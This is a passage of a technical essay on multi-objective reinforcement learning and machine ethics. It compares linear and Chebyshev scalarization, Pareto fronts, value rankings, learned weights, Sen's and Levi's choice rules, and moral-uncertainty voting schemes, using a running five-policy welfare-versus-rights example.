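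The argument from acting therefore shows that an observer could describe the agent as if it had maximized one number, but not that anybody selected the policy that way. An observer would need other evidence to show that, such as the minutes of the council's meeting or the program's source code. The argument supports the claim by Roijers and colleagues that users who inspect the set and pick informally make "an implicit trade-off". It doesn't support their further premise that the user's thinking involves a scalarization function.

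The argument also doesn't show that the agent could have trained on one number. The *reward hypothesis*, which Roijers and colleagues attribute to Sutton, is the claim that everything we mean by goals can be understood as maximizing the expected total of a single reward. They note that to put a multi-objective problem in that form, somebody has to specify a scalarization function and then construct a single-reward problem whose expected total equals the function's value. Specifying the function for B is only the first step. Like the delivery truck's formula, it doesn't work if an engineer applies it to each reward separately.

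All of this concerns one choice. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi bears on the separate question of whether a series of choices over risks and plans has to fit a single set of weights.

### Somebody to ask

The remaining argument is still uncomfortable for anyone who hoped that keeping a front would let them avoid weighing moral objectives against each other. An agent running E scores 3 on rights when it could have scored 10, and the people whose rights suffer can reasonably ask why. The software may have picked E alphabetically, but somebody wrote the software and left that default in place.

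Designers who use weights without much thought also make a tradeoff. Hayes and colleagues describe a common "semi-blind manual process" in which an engineer assigns rewards and penalties, trains the agent, watches what it does and adjusts the numbers until the behaviour seems acceptable. The engineer makes the tradeoff by deciding when to stop adjusting, and may not know what the rejected alternatives were.

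The weights are a poor guide to what the engineer has decided, because outcomes needn't change in proportion to them. With the five policies, raising the weight on welfare from 0.5 to 0.59 changes nothing, since E stays best. At 0.61, A becomes best, and respect for rights falls from 3 to 0. An engineer who raised the weight from 0.59 to 0.61 would have given up rights altogether, possibly without meaning to.

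Separate scores make a decision easier to dispute as well as to explain. Hayes and colleagues imagine a robot that breaks a vase because swerving would have raised the chance of bumping into the family dog by 0.5%. Its owner might dispute the facts, by saying that the robot overestimated the risk, or the tradeoff, by saying that such a small risk was worth taking to save the vase.

### Starting from utility

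Some designers accept that a tradeoff gets made in any case and prefer to make it deliberately. In the *utility-based approach*, as Roijers and colleagues call it, what the designer wants in the end is a policy with high utility for somebody. A front, where one is needed at all, is an intermediate product. They contrast this with an "axiomatic" approach, which takes the Pareto front as the solution by definition. Hayes and colleagues divide the work into five steps:

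1. Collect whatever information is available about the user's utility, including whether it depends on single runs or on the average of many.
2. Decide what kinds of policy to allow. Patients, for example, would probably object to a policy that picks their medicines at random.
3. Work out what set of policies would contain a best one for every utility function that is still possible.
4. Choose or design an algorithm that finds this set.
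5. If the set has more than one member, design a way for the user to choose among them.

Suppose the council can say in step 1 that its utility is linear and that a point of welfare is worth between one and two points of rights. The weight on welfare then lies between 1/2 and 2/3. E is best for weights up to 0.6 and A for weights above that, so step 3 leaves two policies, and the council never needs to look at B or C, although both are on the front. If the council can say only that more of each score is better, step 3 returns the whole front. On this approach, the full front is the right set to compute when the designer knows very little.

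For step 5, Hayes and colleagues mention work by Zintgraf and colleagues, who asked users to compare alternatives and fitted a statistical model of the utility function to the answers. They built into the model the assumption that more of any objective is better.

Supporters of this position also warn against fixing the weights too early. Roijers and colleagues return to the train line that would block a beautiful view. An analyst could put a price on the view by measuring how much value nearby houses lose, but this forces people to express their preferences in an unnatural way, and weighing hypothetical tradeoffs can be much harder than choosing among real alternatives. Hayes and colleagues describe a controller trained to engage a clutch quickly and smoothly. Using one reward for both aims gave acceptable results, but a later study found better policies by trying several utility functions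 on the same task. So someone who intends to scalarize can still have good reasons to look at a set of policies first.

### Weights computed from a ranking of values

Sometimes the people in charge can rank their values but can't give them weights. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, assume that a society has supplied such a ranking. They treat the agent's own task as one more value, called achievement, which may never come first, because they hold that the end doesn't justify the means. The right policy, by their definition, is the one that comes first in the lexicographic ordering of those values. They then look for weights that will make an ordinary single-reward agent learn this policy, a procedure they call *ethical embedding*:

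1. Compute the policies that are best under some set of positive weights.
2. Sort them by the ranking and take the first.
3. Fix the weight on achievement at 1, and use linear programming (a standard method for optimizing under linear constraints) to find the smallest positive weights on the other values that make the chosen policy beat all the rest.
4. Give the agent the weighted sum as its reward and let it learn.

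If rights rank above welfare, the agent chooses C from the five policies. Let the weight on welfare be 1 and the weight on rights be $r$. C beats A if $10r>10$, and it beats E if $10r>8+3r$, so any $r$ above 8/7 is enough to select C. This is the same boundary as before, since weights of 1 and 8/7 give welfare 7/15 of the total weight.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist for any ranking if the environment has finitely many states and actions. Roughly, this condition guarantees a smallest possible loss on the top value and a largest possible gain on the others, so a big enough weight makes the loss outweigh the gain. The weight needed depends on the alternatives. If the agent could also run a policy worth $(1000, 9.9)$, C would still rank first, but $r$ would have to exceed 10,000.

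Their main example is a simulated car on a small grid that has to reach its destination without hitting pedestrians or driving over bumps. Safety ranks first, comfort second and achievement third. The procedure found 14 policies in step 1 and chose one that scored 6 on achievement and had no penalties. A car optimized only for achievement would have scored 10, with 27.5 points of penalties on the other two values. The computed weights were 1 for achievement, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety, so the most important value got the smallest weight.

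This looks odd only if one takes the weights to measure importance. They follow from a choice already made by applying the ranking, much as the function for B followed from choosing B. Unlike that function, the weights are used to train the car, so this is scalarization in the sense of training on one number. The moral judgment is all in the ranking, and it is severe, since it implies that no amount of welfare could make up for the slightest loss of rights. That is why C is chosen despite its welfare score of 0. The guarantee in the paper's title covers what the agent will learn, given a ranking and a reward for each value. The people who supplied the ranking and rewards have to judge whether the ranking is defensible and whether the rewards measure what they should.

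The method also shows how a set of policies can be an intermediate product. In a test with seven objectives and about 820,000 states, computing the set took nearly five hours on average, while the sorting and the linear program together took about a hundredth of a second. If the society changes its ranking, only those last two steps need repeating before the agent trains again.

### Weights learned from questions

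When nobody can supply even a ranking, an agent can infer weights from people's answers. Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, combine two kinds of evidence. Several experts first demonstrate how they would behave, and the algorithm infers a separate reward function from each expert's demonstrations. Then it learns how to weigh these rewards against one another:

1. It starts with a uniform probability distribution over the possible weights.
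2. It trains the agent for a while on the average of those weights.
3. It shows an expert two of the agent's recent runs, selected so that either answer would rule out a lot of weights, and asks which is better.
4. It updates the distribution, and returns to step 2 with the new average.

The update assumes that the expert is more likely to prefer run $i$ to run $j$ the further ahead $i$ is in weighted reward:

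$$p(i \succ j \mid \mathbf w)=\frac{e^{\mathbf w\cdot \mathbf r_i}}{e^{\mathbf w\cdot \mathbf r_i}+e^{\mathbf w\cdot \mathbf r_j}}$$

Suppose the two runs have the scores of E and A. Under equal weights, E leads by 5.5 to 5, so the expert should prefer E with a probability of about 0.62. With 0.7 on welfare and 0.3 on rights, A leads by 7 to 6.5, and the probability of preferring E falls to 0.38. If the expert answers "E", the credibility of equal weights relative to the 0.7/0.3 weights rises by a factor of about 1.65. Because the model is linear, no series of answers could make B the best policy.

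Until the first answer arrives, the agent trains on the average of all allowed weights, which by symmetry means equal weights. The tradeoff that equal weights imply depends on the units of the rewards. Peschl and colleagues divide each inferred reward by the total that an imitator of that expert achieves, which in effect treats each expert's own standard of success as one unit. This convention is reasonable, but it is also an intertheoretic comparison, or something very like one.

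The MORAL paper tested its method in two simulated grid worlds. In one, a building is on fire and six people are lost in it. The agent earns reward for time spent at a fire extinguisher, and learns from demonstrations that people need rescuing. The simulated expert always preferred the run that saved more people, and used time at the extinguisher to break ties. After 25 comparisons by the expert, the agent saved 5.76 people on average and spent about 40 time steps at the extinguisher. A rival method that learns a single reward directly from comparisons needed 1,000 of them to save 5.62 people, and spent only 12 time steps at the extinguisher. The test somewhat favours MORAL, which also had the demonstrations and a ready-made reward for fighting the fire.

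The other world contained packages to deliver, people to help, dirty tiles to clean and vases to avoid. One demonstrator helped people and the other cleaned, but both kept away from the vases. Peschl and colleagues then had a hostile expert prefer whichever run broke more vases. The agent still learned to break fewer, because both inferred rewards discouraged breaking them and the method doesn't allow negative weights. The expert's answers could only settle what the demonstrators disagreed about, and this protection works only if every demonstrator behaves safely.

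Although the demonstrations come from several experts, the method relies on "a single expert" to determine which policy on the front the agent adopts. A human expert could be asked to justify the tradeoff, but in these experiments the expert was a short program, and the agent learned the tradeoff that the researchers had written into it.

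## The case for choosing without a complete ranking

Both ethical embedding and MORAL end with a set of weights, one computed from a ranking of values and the other learned from an expert's answers. On a third view, an agent running E has made a tradeoff, but nobody needs an exchange rate, or even a complete ranking of the policies, to choose E well. The view's best-known defender, the economist Amartya Sen, gives a practical reason for it in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997). People may have to choose even if they haven't finished judging the options, which he calls "decisional inescapability".

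### Maximal and optimal options

Sen calls an option *optimal* if it is at least as good as every other available option, and *maximal* if no available option is better. Suppose a person's only firm moral judgment about the five policies is that each is better than any it dominates. Then none of the five is optimal. A, for instance, isn't at least as good as C, because she hasn't ranked the two. But A, B, C and E are all maximal, so the maximal options are exactly the Pareto front. Her preferences are *incomplete* because she hasn't ranked some pairs, even as equally good.

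Jitendranath (2024), in *Optimization and Beyond*, attacks Sen's rule but also states the result that makes it widely usable. As long as the preferences contain no cycle (such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x), a finite list always has at least one maximal option. He also quotes Sen's conclusion that "only an ass will wait for optimization", which comes from Sen's version of Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two haystacks. The donkey is usually indifferent between the haystacks, but in Sen's version it can't rank them, though it knows that either is better than starving. Both haystacks are then maximal and neither is optimal.

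Sen's rule of choosing a maximal option does not maximize a hidden utility function. Any single choice can be described as maximizing some number, but no fixed set of numbers fits the rule's choices from every list. If only A and D are available, both are maximal, so they need the same number. If only A and B are available, they also need the same number. B would then have the same number as D, although B dominates D.

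### Neither better nor equal

The *small-improvement argument* is meant to show that an unranked pair is not simply a tie. Suppose a council has thought hard about C and E and judges neither to be better. An engineer then improves E slightly, to E⁺ = (8.1, 3).

1. E⁺ is better than E.
2. If C and E were equally good, anything better than E would also be better than C.
3. So E⁺ would be better than C.
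4. But the council still doesn't judge E⁺ to be better than C. A tenth of a point of welfare hasn't settled the matter.
5. So the council doesn't regard C and E as equally good.

In *Optimization and Maximization*, Gray gives an example with the same structure, in which somebody can't rank saving a human life against either of two cash prizes, one slightly larger than the other. No option is optimal, but saving the life and taking the larger prize are both maximal.

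One objection is that the council may not know which policy is better. Someone who can't tell which of two boxes is heavier still can't tell after a gram is added to one, yet one box may well be heavier. This is a good objection to the claim that C and E have no true ranking. It matters less for Sen's rule, because the council has to choose in either case.

The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks such pairs can stand in a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being *on a par*. She starts with a policy that does almost nothing for welfare or rights, which is clearly worse than C, and imagines improving it in tiny steps until it becomes E. She finds it implausible that one tiny step could make two comparable options incomparable, so she concludes that C and E are comparable. Since neither is better and they aren't equal, some other relation must hold. Critics can answer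 that tiny steps sometimes do add up, as when a man goes bald one hair at a time. Sen's rule gives the same result whether C and E are on a par or incomparable, but parity would mean that somebody who picks E has at least compared it with C.

### Agreement among several utility functions

Incomplete preferences can be as orderly as complete ones. In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann developed a theory of expected utility without the assumption that people can rank every pair. He showed that, under suitable conditions, some utility function agrees with all the preferences a person does have. But that function also ranks the pairs she leaves unranked, so nobody could recover her preferences from it. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok solved this problem by using a set $U$ of functions:

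$$p \succsim q \iff \mathbb{E}_p[u]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_q[u]\quad\text{for every } u\in U$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes), and $p\succsim q$ means the person finds $p$ at least as good as $q$. Such a set exists if her preferences are transitive and continuous and satisfy *independence*, meaning that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportions, never changes how they compare. The person then behaves like a committee that ranks one lottery above another only when its members agree.

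Suppose a council has two members who score policies with linear weights, one putting 0.1 on welfare and the other 0.9. The council prefers one policy to another only if both members do, in which case anyone whose weight lies between theirs does too. Each member scalarizes, but the council has no single number that ranks the policies.

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule than Sen's. He first developed it for people who can't settle on one probability distribution. Under his rule, they should choose only *E-admissible* options, which are those with the highest expected utility under at least one distribution they regard as permissible. For conflicts of value, Levi used a parallel rule called *V-admissibility*. As Jitendranath describes it, the chooser has several permissible ways of scoring the options, and every weighted mixture of these is also permissible. An option is V-admissible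 if it ranks first under at least one permissible scoring, including the mixtures.

| Policy | Score with 0.1 on welfare | With 0.5 | With 0.9 | Maximal (Sen) | Best under some permissible weight (Levi) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 9 | yes | yes |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | yes | **no** |
| C | 9 | 5 | 1 | yes | yes |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 | no | no |
| E | 3.5 | 5.5 | 7.5 | yes | yes |

Neither member ranks E first, so E passes Levi's rule only because the rule also counts mixtures of the members. B passes Sen's rule because the first member ranks it above A and E and the second ranks it above C. It fails Levi's rule because no linear weights rank it first. The rules differ here partly because the members' weights are so far apart. If the weights were 0.4 and 0.7, both members would rank E above B, and both rules would leave only A, C and E.

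A good argument for Levi's rule is that somebody who picks B can't point to any permissible view that recommends it. Sen's supporters can reply that B gives each member a score of 4, while every other policy leaves one of them with less, so a council that wants to avoid badly disappointing either member has a reason to pick B. Levi's rule also requires numerical scores that can be mixed, whereas Sen's requires only rankings. Because Levi's rule allows only options that some set of linear weights would select, each individual choice under it can be described as maximizing a weighted sum, even though nobody has to specify the weights.

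### Counting regrets

Neither rule determines which of the remaining options to run, so an agent needs a procedure for choosing. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) uses *hypothetical retrospection*, which comes from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. People imagine each way a decision could turn out and ask, from that point, whether it was right given what they knew beforehand. A company that researches a drug with a 50% chance of saving lives has no reason to regret its choice if the research fails, but it would have reason to regret making a beauty product instead.

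The agent's problem is a *multi-moral Markov decision process*, in which each moral theory has its own kind of score. A utilitarian score can be a number, while the score for a ban on stealing records only whether anybody stole. Stakeholders can rank the theories or leave them level. The method has five steps:

1. A planning algorithm finds the policies that no other policy dominates.
2. For each of these, it lists every possible course of events and its probability.
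3. It compares each course of events with those of rival policies, one theory at a time. It records an objection if the rival's turned out better by that theory and the rival policy was also expected to do better by it.
4. It cancels the objection if a higher-ranked theory favours the policy under attack.
5. It weights the remaining objections by probability, adds them up, and selects the policy with the lowest total, called its *non-acceptability*.

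In the main example, Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have her permission to take it. In the simplest version, a new supply arrives after two hours, and Hal has a 0.6 probability of dying in each hour he waits. If he steals the insulin, the probability is 0.6 that both survive, 0.15 that only Hal dies, 0.15 that only Carla dies, and 0.1 that both die. Each death scores −10, so waiting has an expected utility of −8.4 and stealing has one of −5.

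If we compare only those two policies and rank utilitarianism equally with an absolute ban on stealing, Hal should wait. Waiting gives him a 0.84 probability of dying, and if he dies there is a utilitarian objection, because he could have stolen and both might have lived. If he steals, there is an objection under the ban whatever happens. Weighted by probability, the objections total 0.84 for waiting and 1 for stealing.

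Kolker and colleagues ran a larger simulation with ten-minute steps, a risk of arrest and the option of leaving money for Carla. When Hal's and Carla's welfare were separate theories of equal rank, the selected policy was to steal, with a non-acceptability of 0.109. When Carla's welfare ranked first, the policy was to wait. Adding a ban on stealing as a third theory of equal rank raised the non-acceptability to 0.237, but the policy was still to steal, probably because Hal dies about nine times in ten in this version, often before he reaches the insulin, so the ban is seldom broken.

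The method needs no common unit, because an objection depends only on which of two results is better. Tripling the utilitarian scores would leave every objection in place. But the last step selects by a single number, and objections from every theory count equally toward it, so the list of theories has much the same effect as weights. For example, if stakeholders listed two versions of utilitarianism with identical verdicts, the total for waiting would double to 1.68, and the method would select stealing for Hal.

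The number is also somewhat ambiguous. Kolker and colleagues define it in two ways, which they treat as equivalent. The first is the probability of a regrettable outcome, counted for each theory, and the second counts every objection from every rival outcome. If A, B, C and E are policies that always deliver exactly their listed scores, the first count gives A and C 1 each and B and E 2 each, so an extreme policy would beat both compromises. The second count gives all four policies 3, because each has three rivals and each rival beats it on one objective.

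### Letting theories vote

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, the agent chooses its actions by a vote among moral theories. Ecoffet and Lehman propose two voting systems meant to make each theory's influence depend on the agent's degree of belief in it and not on the scale of its scores.

In *Nash voting*, every theory starts with the same budget. At each step, a separate learning program for each theory draws on that budget to cast votes for or against the available actions. The agent multiplies each theory's votes by its degree of belief in that theory and takes the action with the highest total. The programs train against each other, and each is trained to maximize its own theory's score.

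Ecoffet and Lehman tested this on simulated trolley problems. A runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent pulls a switch, which diverts it onto one bystander. As X grows, it should take less belief in utilitarianism to justify pulling the switch. Under Nash voting, the theory given more belief won regardless of X, because both programs used all their votes on the single decision. When each run contained two trolley problems, the programs could benefit from saving votes, and X slightly affected the outcome.

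In another test the agent could push a large man onto the track, divert the trolley onto two people, or do nothing:

| Theory | Push the man | Divert onto two people | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Diverting the trolley is the obvious compromise when X is large, but Nash voting essentially never chose it. Training was also often unstable.

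*Variance voting* removes the tactics. The agent computes each theory's expected score $Q_i$ for each action, subtracts that theory's average $\mu_i$ over the actions, divides by its typical spread $\sigma_i$, and takes the action with the highest weighted sum:

$$\arg\max_a \sum_i C_i\,\frac{Q_i(s,a)-\mu_i(s)}{\sigma_i}$$

where $C_i$ is the degree of belief in theory $i$. In the trolley tests this system took the stakes into account, and it chose the compromise when the two degrees of belief were fairly close.

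We can see the effect of the division by treating the five policies as five actions in one decision, with equal belief in a welfare theory and a rights theory. The welfare scores have a standard deviation of about 3.58 and the rights scores about 3.29. E wins with 0.27, ahead of C with 0.21 and A with 0.09. Tripling the rights scores doesn't change the result, because their spread triples too. But this is still a weighted sum, with about 0.48 of the weight on welfare, so B could never win. Ecoffet and Lehman point out that once the spreads are fixed, their system is equivalent to training on one combined reward. It scalarizes in all three senses, with an exchange rate set by the spread of the scores.

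The spread also depends on options the agent doesn't choose. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action to the first trolley problem, worth −300 to utilitarianism and −10 to deontology. The agent never chose it, but in many cases it stopped pulling the switch. In a simplified calculation, with X spread evenly between 1 and 10, equal belief in both theories and one decision per run, the agent pulls the switch when X is above about 6. With the doomsday action available, X would have to exceed 32. Deleting dominated actions would fix this example, but not every case. Adding a policy worth (−20, 11) to the five changes the winner from E to C, although the new policy is on the front and doesn't win.

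Nash voting was unaffected by the doomsday action and has no fixed weights to uncover. It adds up votes to choose an action, but those votes aren't a fixed function of the policies' scores. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect, without a proof, that it can sometimes choose an action that every theory ranks below the same alternative. If so, no increasing utility function could describe its choices. That would make it the procedure furthest from scalarization, but it would also mean that it could choose D.

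### Thresholds and priorities

A designer can also set a minimum score on one objective and maximize another among the options that meet it. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas describe a similar rule in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, where the agent first tries to reach a threshold on the safety objective and then maximizes performance. Among the five policies, E has the highest welfare of those that score at least 3 on rights. Raising the minimum to 4 selects B, which no set of linear weights can select.

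This rule still implies exchange rates, although it appears to avoid them. Below the floor, it treats rights as infinitely more important than welfare, and above the floor it treats further gains in rights as worthless. For these policies, the rule can be written as $100\times\min(\text{rights},3)+\text{welfare}$, which gives E 308, B 304, D 303, C 300 and A 10. A threshold is therefore a nonlinear scalarization, though people may find a minimum easier to discuss than a rate.

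Smith and colleagues worry that designers may not know the right threshold in advance. They also expect that a strict rule about the worst-scoring objective, applied to dozens of objectives, would usually favour doing nothing, since almost any action makes at least one objective worse. Their own functions explicitly scalarize the objectives by scaling each one, applying a curve that penalizes losses heavily, and adding the results. The choice of curve can change which option wins. With $1-e^{-x}$, B beats E by 1.963 to 1.950. With $\ln(x+1)$, the positive-score part of the function they found gave the fastest learning, E beats B by 3.58 to 3.22.

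Dargasz's robot doesn't add up moral scores when duties clash. If it ignores a drowning swimmer, a "moral judge", which could be a group of stakeholders, tells it that the swimmer was a reason to attempt a rescue, and the robot adds a rule. Later corrections teach it which of two rules comes first when it can't follow both. No summed score lies behind this order, but it still settles each clash it covers in favour of one duty, and the judge has to supply it.

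### Drawing lots

If several policies are maximal, an agent could pick one at random. The best-known version for moral theories is the *random dictator*, which picks a theory with a probability equal to the agent's degree of belief in it and takes the action that theory ranks first. In an example from Ecoffet and Lehman, one theory scores three actions 0, 99 and 100, and another scores them 100, 99 and 0. The middle action nearly satisfies both theories, but the random dictator never takes it.

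Rare draws are a more serious problem. Suppose the agent gives 0.1% of its belief to a theory that favours shutting down the internet forever. If it draws a theory at every step, it has about a 63% chance of drawing that one within a thousand steps. Drawing only once, before deployment, would reduce the risk. But Ecoffet and Lehman note that many teams would deploy many agents, each with its own draw, and that every change in the degrees of belief would seem to call for a new draw. Kolker and colleagues exclude randomized policies partly because chance is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions.

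An even draw from the front uses no formula for comparing policies, but it isn't neutral, because the result depends on which policies somebody happened to train. If the designer adds ten policies that closely resemble A and stay on the front, most draws will pick a policy that favours welfare. An even draw can also be worse on both objectives than another mix of the same policies. Drawing evenly from A, B, C and E gives an average result of (5.5, 4.25), while running E 70% of the time and C 30% of the time gives (5.6, 5.1).

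### Is the pick arbitrary?

Jitendranath objects to Sen's rule itself, no matter how the agent picks. His main example is *Sophie's Choice*, in which a guard in a Nazi camp tells a mother to choose which of her two children will live. She can't rank the options, so both are maximal, and by Sen's rule she is justified in picking either. Jitendranath finds this unacceptable. Like Chang, he describes hard choices as ones in which reasons "run out", and he thinks that when they do, no choice is rationally justified.

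Jitendranath supports this with a proof, in which a choice is hard if none of its options is justified. Every list of one or two options contains a maximal one, so by Sen's rule no such list is hard. He then proposes that if a list isn't hard, and neither is the choice between a new option and any option chosen from that list, then adding the new option can't make the list hard. Any finite list can be built by adding options one at a time, so under Sen's rule no finite list is hard. Jitendranath holds that hard choices do exist, so he rejects Sen's rule.

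The proof is valid, but a lot depends on its definition of a hard choice. A defender of Sen can say that a choice is hard when the options are unranked and the stakes are terrible, and that Sophie's choice is therefore hard even though it would not be irrational for her to name either child. She lacks a reason to name one child rather than the other.

Sen's donkey raises the same issue. It has an excellent reason to eat, because starving is worse. Jitendranath replies that if the donkey's evaluation already includes the harm of starving, it should rank the haystacks as equal, and if that harm is new information, the information has completed the ranking. This reply seems mistaken, because knowing that both haystacks are better than starvation doesn't show that they are equally good. The donkey might still be undecided if one haystack were made slightly larger. An agent with the five policies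 has a reason not to choose D, and a reason to act at all if delay is harmful, but its ranking may give it no reason to choose E rather than C.

Jitendranath's argument is stronger when more inquiry is possible. He imagines a doctor early in the COVID-19 pandemic who can't rank prescribing an unproven and possibly dangerous mixture of drugs against not prescribing it. Treating the two options as equally good and picking one would be a mistake if trial results could still settle the question. An agent makes the same mistake if it picks at random from a Pareto front when it could easily have asked the council.

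When further inquiry no longer helps, the way a choice is made can still justify it where the scores don't. Sen observes that preferences may depend on how a choice is made, including who makes it. People whose rights suffer under E might accept the result of a vote they took part in, but reject the same result if the software had loaded E by default. A vote doesn't make E better than C or protect against money pumps, in which a series of separately acceptable trades leaves the agent worse off by its own standards. But it answers at least part of the complaint about arbitrariness, because those people can ask for a fair procedure even where nobody can give them a ranking.

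## What linear weights miss when a front is not convex

No linear weights select B. With weight $w$ on welfare, A scores $10w$, C scores $10(1-w)$, and B always scores 4. A's and C's scores add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or higher.

A point on the front is *supported* if some choice of linear weights makes it best. No choice makes B best, so B is *unsupported*. On a graph of welfare against rights, the straight line from C to E passes above and to the right of B, so the front has a dent at B and is not convex. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning*, explain that linear weights find only the convex part of a front, and that if the whole front curves inwards, they find only its endpoints. If E weren't available, for example, every choice of weights here would return one of the endpoints, A or C.

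B falls well short of being best under any linear weights. A policy with equal scores would need about 5.33 on each objective, a third more than B scores.

### Tossing a coin between A and C

Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin before each run, and runs A on heads and C on tails. Its average result is

$$\tfrac12(10,0)+\tfrac12(0,10)=(5,5),$$

which dominates B. If the agent may toss coins, and only average scores matter, B is no longer on the front and the weights were right to pass it over.

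The same thing happens in general. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning: Convexity, Stationarity and Pareto Optimality*, proved that the achievable value vectors form a convex set if policies may be stochastic, meaning that they may choose actions at random. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, showed that with finitely many states and actions the set is also a polytope, a shape with corners and flat faces. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives a compact proof:

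1. For each state and action, record how often a policy takes that action in that state, with later steps counting for less because of the discount factor.
2. The expected score on each objective is a weighted sum of these frequencies, with the rewards as the weights.
3. The possible lists of frequencies form a polytope, and its corners belong to deterministic policies, which never choose at random.
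4. A polytope is still a polytope after every point in it has gone through the same weighted sums, so the value vectors form one too.

A convex set has no dents, so at any point on its outer edge one can draw a straight line (a plane, with three objectives) that leaves the whole set on one side. The slope of that line gives the weights under which the point is best. Linear weights can therefore reach every point on the front when policies are stochastic. In the running example, the new front consists of two straight segments, from C to E and from E to A. Using E two-thirds of the time and C one-third gives the best balanced point on this front, which averages $(5.33, 5.33)$.

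### Zero weights, ties and disagreements about facts

One limit of the guarantee is that a zero weight can let a dominated policy tie for the highest weighted score. Strictly positive weights avoid this, and Qiu and colleagues prove that with stochastic policies such weights can reach the entire front.

Ties cause more trouble. At the boundary between C and E, where the weight on welfare is exactly 7/15, both policies and every mixture of them score 5.33. The balanced mixture is therefore optimal under these weights, as the theorem guarantees, but it ties with infinitely many other points, and an algorithm may return any of them. So although $(5.33, 5.33)$ counts as reachable by linear weights, a designer who wants that point in particular can't guarantee it by setting them.

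Somebody who already knows the point she wants can try to set the probabilities directly. Deschamps and colleagues report that Lu, Herman and Yu found this infeasible in practice when the agent randomizes at each state, and that they proposed an algorithm that modifies the reward instead. The calculation is easier when the designer has a full model of the environment. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, work out the front for agents that run indefinitely and whose scores are long-run averages per step. They assume finitely many states and actions, and a system that settles into the same long-run pattern wherever it starts. Under those assumptions:

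- The front is a continuous surface made of flat pieces, and each corner belongs to a deterministic policy.
- Policies at neighbouring corners differ in what they do in exactly one state.
- The agent can reach any point on the edge between two neighbouring corners by randomizing in that one state, with a probability given by a formula.

The probability depends on how often each policy visits the state where they differ. Suppose the first policy spends 20% of its time there and the second 10%. To land halfway between their scores, the agent must take the first policy's action with probability $0.2/(0.2+0.1)$, or two-thirds, because a fair coin would give a different mix. Luo and Pappas apply these results to a sensor that has to balance accurate estimates against the energy cost of transmitting, and compute its front without solving a separate optimization problem for each set of weights.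 (How many corners a front can have is a separate difficulty.)

Convexity is also harder to guarantee when the objectives come with different beliefs about the world. Two moral theories might disagree about what an action would cause as well as about how good the result would be. In an example from Grand-Clément, an agent can repeatedly try either of two actions. Only the first action works on one model of the world, with a reward of 1, and only the second works on the other, with a reward of 4. Each step of delay halves the reward. An agent that tosses a fair coin at every step gets expected rewards of about $(0.67, 2.67)$ on the two models. Trying the first action and then the second gives $(1, 2)$, and the opposite order gives $(0.5, 4)$. Tossing one coin at the start to choose between these two plans gives $(0.75, 3)$, which is better on both models than tossing a coin at every step.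 The set of achievable vectors is still convex here, but only if the agent can remember what it has already tried. Finding the best policy for given weights can also become computationally intractable, even with two models and equal weights.

### Chebyshev scalarization

If the agent may not randomize, B stays on the front, and a designer who wants to reach it by a formula needs one that isn't a weighted sum. The standard choice is *Chebyshev scalarization*, the "Tchebycheff function" that Roijers and colleagues described. With $\mathbf z$ as the ideal point (the best achievable score on each objective separately) and $\lambda_i$ as the weights, the formula is

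$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_i\ \lambda_i\,\big(z_i-V_i^{\pi}\big)$$

The ideal point is $(10,10)$, which no policy achieves. With equal weights of 1/2:

| Policy | Shortfall on welfare | Shortfall on rights | Largest weighted shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (10, 0) | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| B (4, 4) | 6 | 6 | **3** |
| C (0, 10) | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| D (3, 3) | 7 | 7 | 3.5 |
| E (8, 3) | 2 | 7 | 3.5 |

This formula selects B. Qiu and colleagues prefer it to linear weights partly because it can reach every policy on the front, whether or not the front is convex, and gives the designer more control where linear weights would produce a tie. If the agent is instead allowed to randomize, equal weights select the mixture at $(5.33, 5.33)$, with a largest weighted shortfall of about 2.33.

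The last two rows of the table show a defect in the formula. D ties with E, although E dominates it, because the formula counts only the larger shortfall and not E's five extra points of welfare. If B weren't available, the agent might run D. A policy that is the sole best under the formula is always on the front, but one that ties for best may not be. Adding a small multiple of the total score breaks such ties, as in the function constructed earlier for B.

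The formula is also harder to train with than a weighted sum. Standard algorithms depend on the Bellman equation, which treats the value of a state as the reward from the next step plus the value of what follows, and Luo and Pappas note that nonlinear formulas break this additivity. According to Chen and colleagues, taking a maximum also slows gradient-based training, because the direction of improvement changes abruptly when a different objective becomes the worst. To get around such difficulties, Qiu and colleagues rewrite the problem in a form their algorithm can handle, and *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Hairi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a weighted Chebyshev formula in an actor-critic method, in which one network chooses actions and another estimates how good they are.

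A non-convex front is a good reason not to use linear weights, but critics of weighted sums sometimes present it as a reason not to scalarize. Chebyshev scalarization also turns each value vector into one number and takes the best, so using it to select B is scalarizing just as much as using a weighted sum to select E.

### When the coin is acceptable

The coin beats B only on average scores. Suppose a council values a policy by its lower score, so that $u=\min$, and each policy always yields exactly the scores in its vector. The council's choice between the coin and B then depends on whether it applies $u$ to the average scores over many runs (SER) or to each run separately (ESR).

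| Option | Average result | Utility under SER | Utility under ESR |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | (4, 4) | 4 | **4** |
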